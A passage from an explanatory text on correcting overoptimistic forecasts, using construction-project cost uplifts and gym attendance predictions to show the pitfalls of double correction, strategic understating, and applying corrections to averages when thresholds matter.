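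Planners of large construction projects have the same problem. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared the predicted and actual costs of past projects to calculate "uplifts", percentages that planners add to new estimates. Grushka-Cockayne, Read and De Reyck (2012), in *Planning for the planning fallacy*, object that these uplifts differ by country and type of project, so an uplift for single-span bridges would not help with double-span bridges. They had data on 4,000 projects from two sources. Practically every project from one source went over budget, while projects from the other had little or no overrun. A standard uplift would have made the estimates for the second group worse.

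### Correcting only once

People may have already corrected their own predictions, as the gym members did after reading that earlier participants were too optimistic. Suppose a member who would have forecast 12 visits in four weeks reads this message and forecasts 8 instead. Subtracting the usual 4.3 visits would give 3.7, although she will probably make about 8. In the actual survey, the message removed only part of the error, so the forecasts still needed correcting, but by less than before. The analyst would have to estimate this smaller correction from members who had read the same message.

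Two people in an organisation can also correct the same forecast without realising it. If a gym's manager reduces a forecast of 11.5 visits to 7.2 and passes it on without explanation, a finance director who also knows that members are optimistic may multiply it by 0.63 again and budget for 4.5. The manager can prevent this by reporting both figures and noting how they differ.

People may also change their estimates because they know a correction is coming. Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues imagine contractors who understate costs by 20% because they know that the client will add 25%. A contractor who expects a job to cost £100,000 would then quote £80,000, and the client's correction would bring the figure back to £100,000. The client would believe that this figure included an allowance for overruns when it did not.

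### Correcting before other calculations

A prediction should be corrected before it is used in any calculation whose result isn't proportional to it. Suppose someone pays $70 a month for a membership and expects to go 10 times, or $7 a visit. If people like her make half as many visits as they predict, she will go 5 times and pay $14 a visit. Halving the $7 instead would give $3.50 and make the membership look like a better bargain than she first thought, when it is a worse one.

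Correcting the average isn't enough when the outcome depends on a threshold. For example, a gym might offer a $30 gift card to anyone who goes nine times in their first six weeks, and want to know what this will cost for 1,000 new members. If the members expect to make 18 visits each, this suggests that nearly all of them will earn the card and that the gym will pay almost $30,000. Correcting the average to the control group's 9.41 visits doesn't change this conclusion, since 9.41 is still more than nine. But only 48% of the control group went that often, because a few very frequent visitors pulled up the average. At that rate the gym would pay $14,400, or about $17,000 if the offer raised the share by nine or ten percentage points, as similar rewards did in the study of new members.

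To estimate whether members will reach a threshold, the analyst has to correct each member's prediction, allow for how much individuals differ from their corrected figures, and then apply the threshold. Suppose an existing member forecasts 16 visits in four weeks and will receive a bonus for making at least 12. Subtracting 4.3 gives a corrected forecast of 11.7. Individual errors in the gym survey had a standard deviation of 6.6 visits, so if they roughly followed a bell curve, her chance of earning the bonus is about one half. Ignoring this variation would make her seem certain to earn the bonus based on her own forecast, or certain to miss it based on the corrected one.
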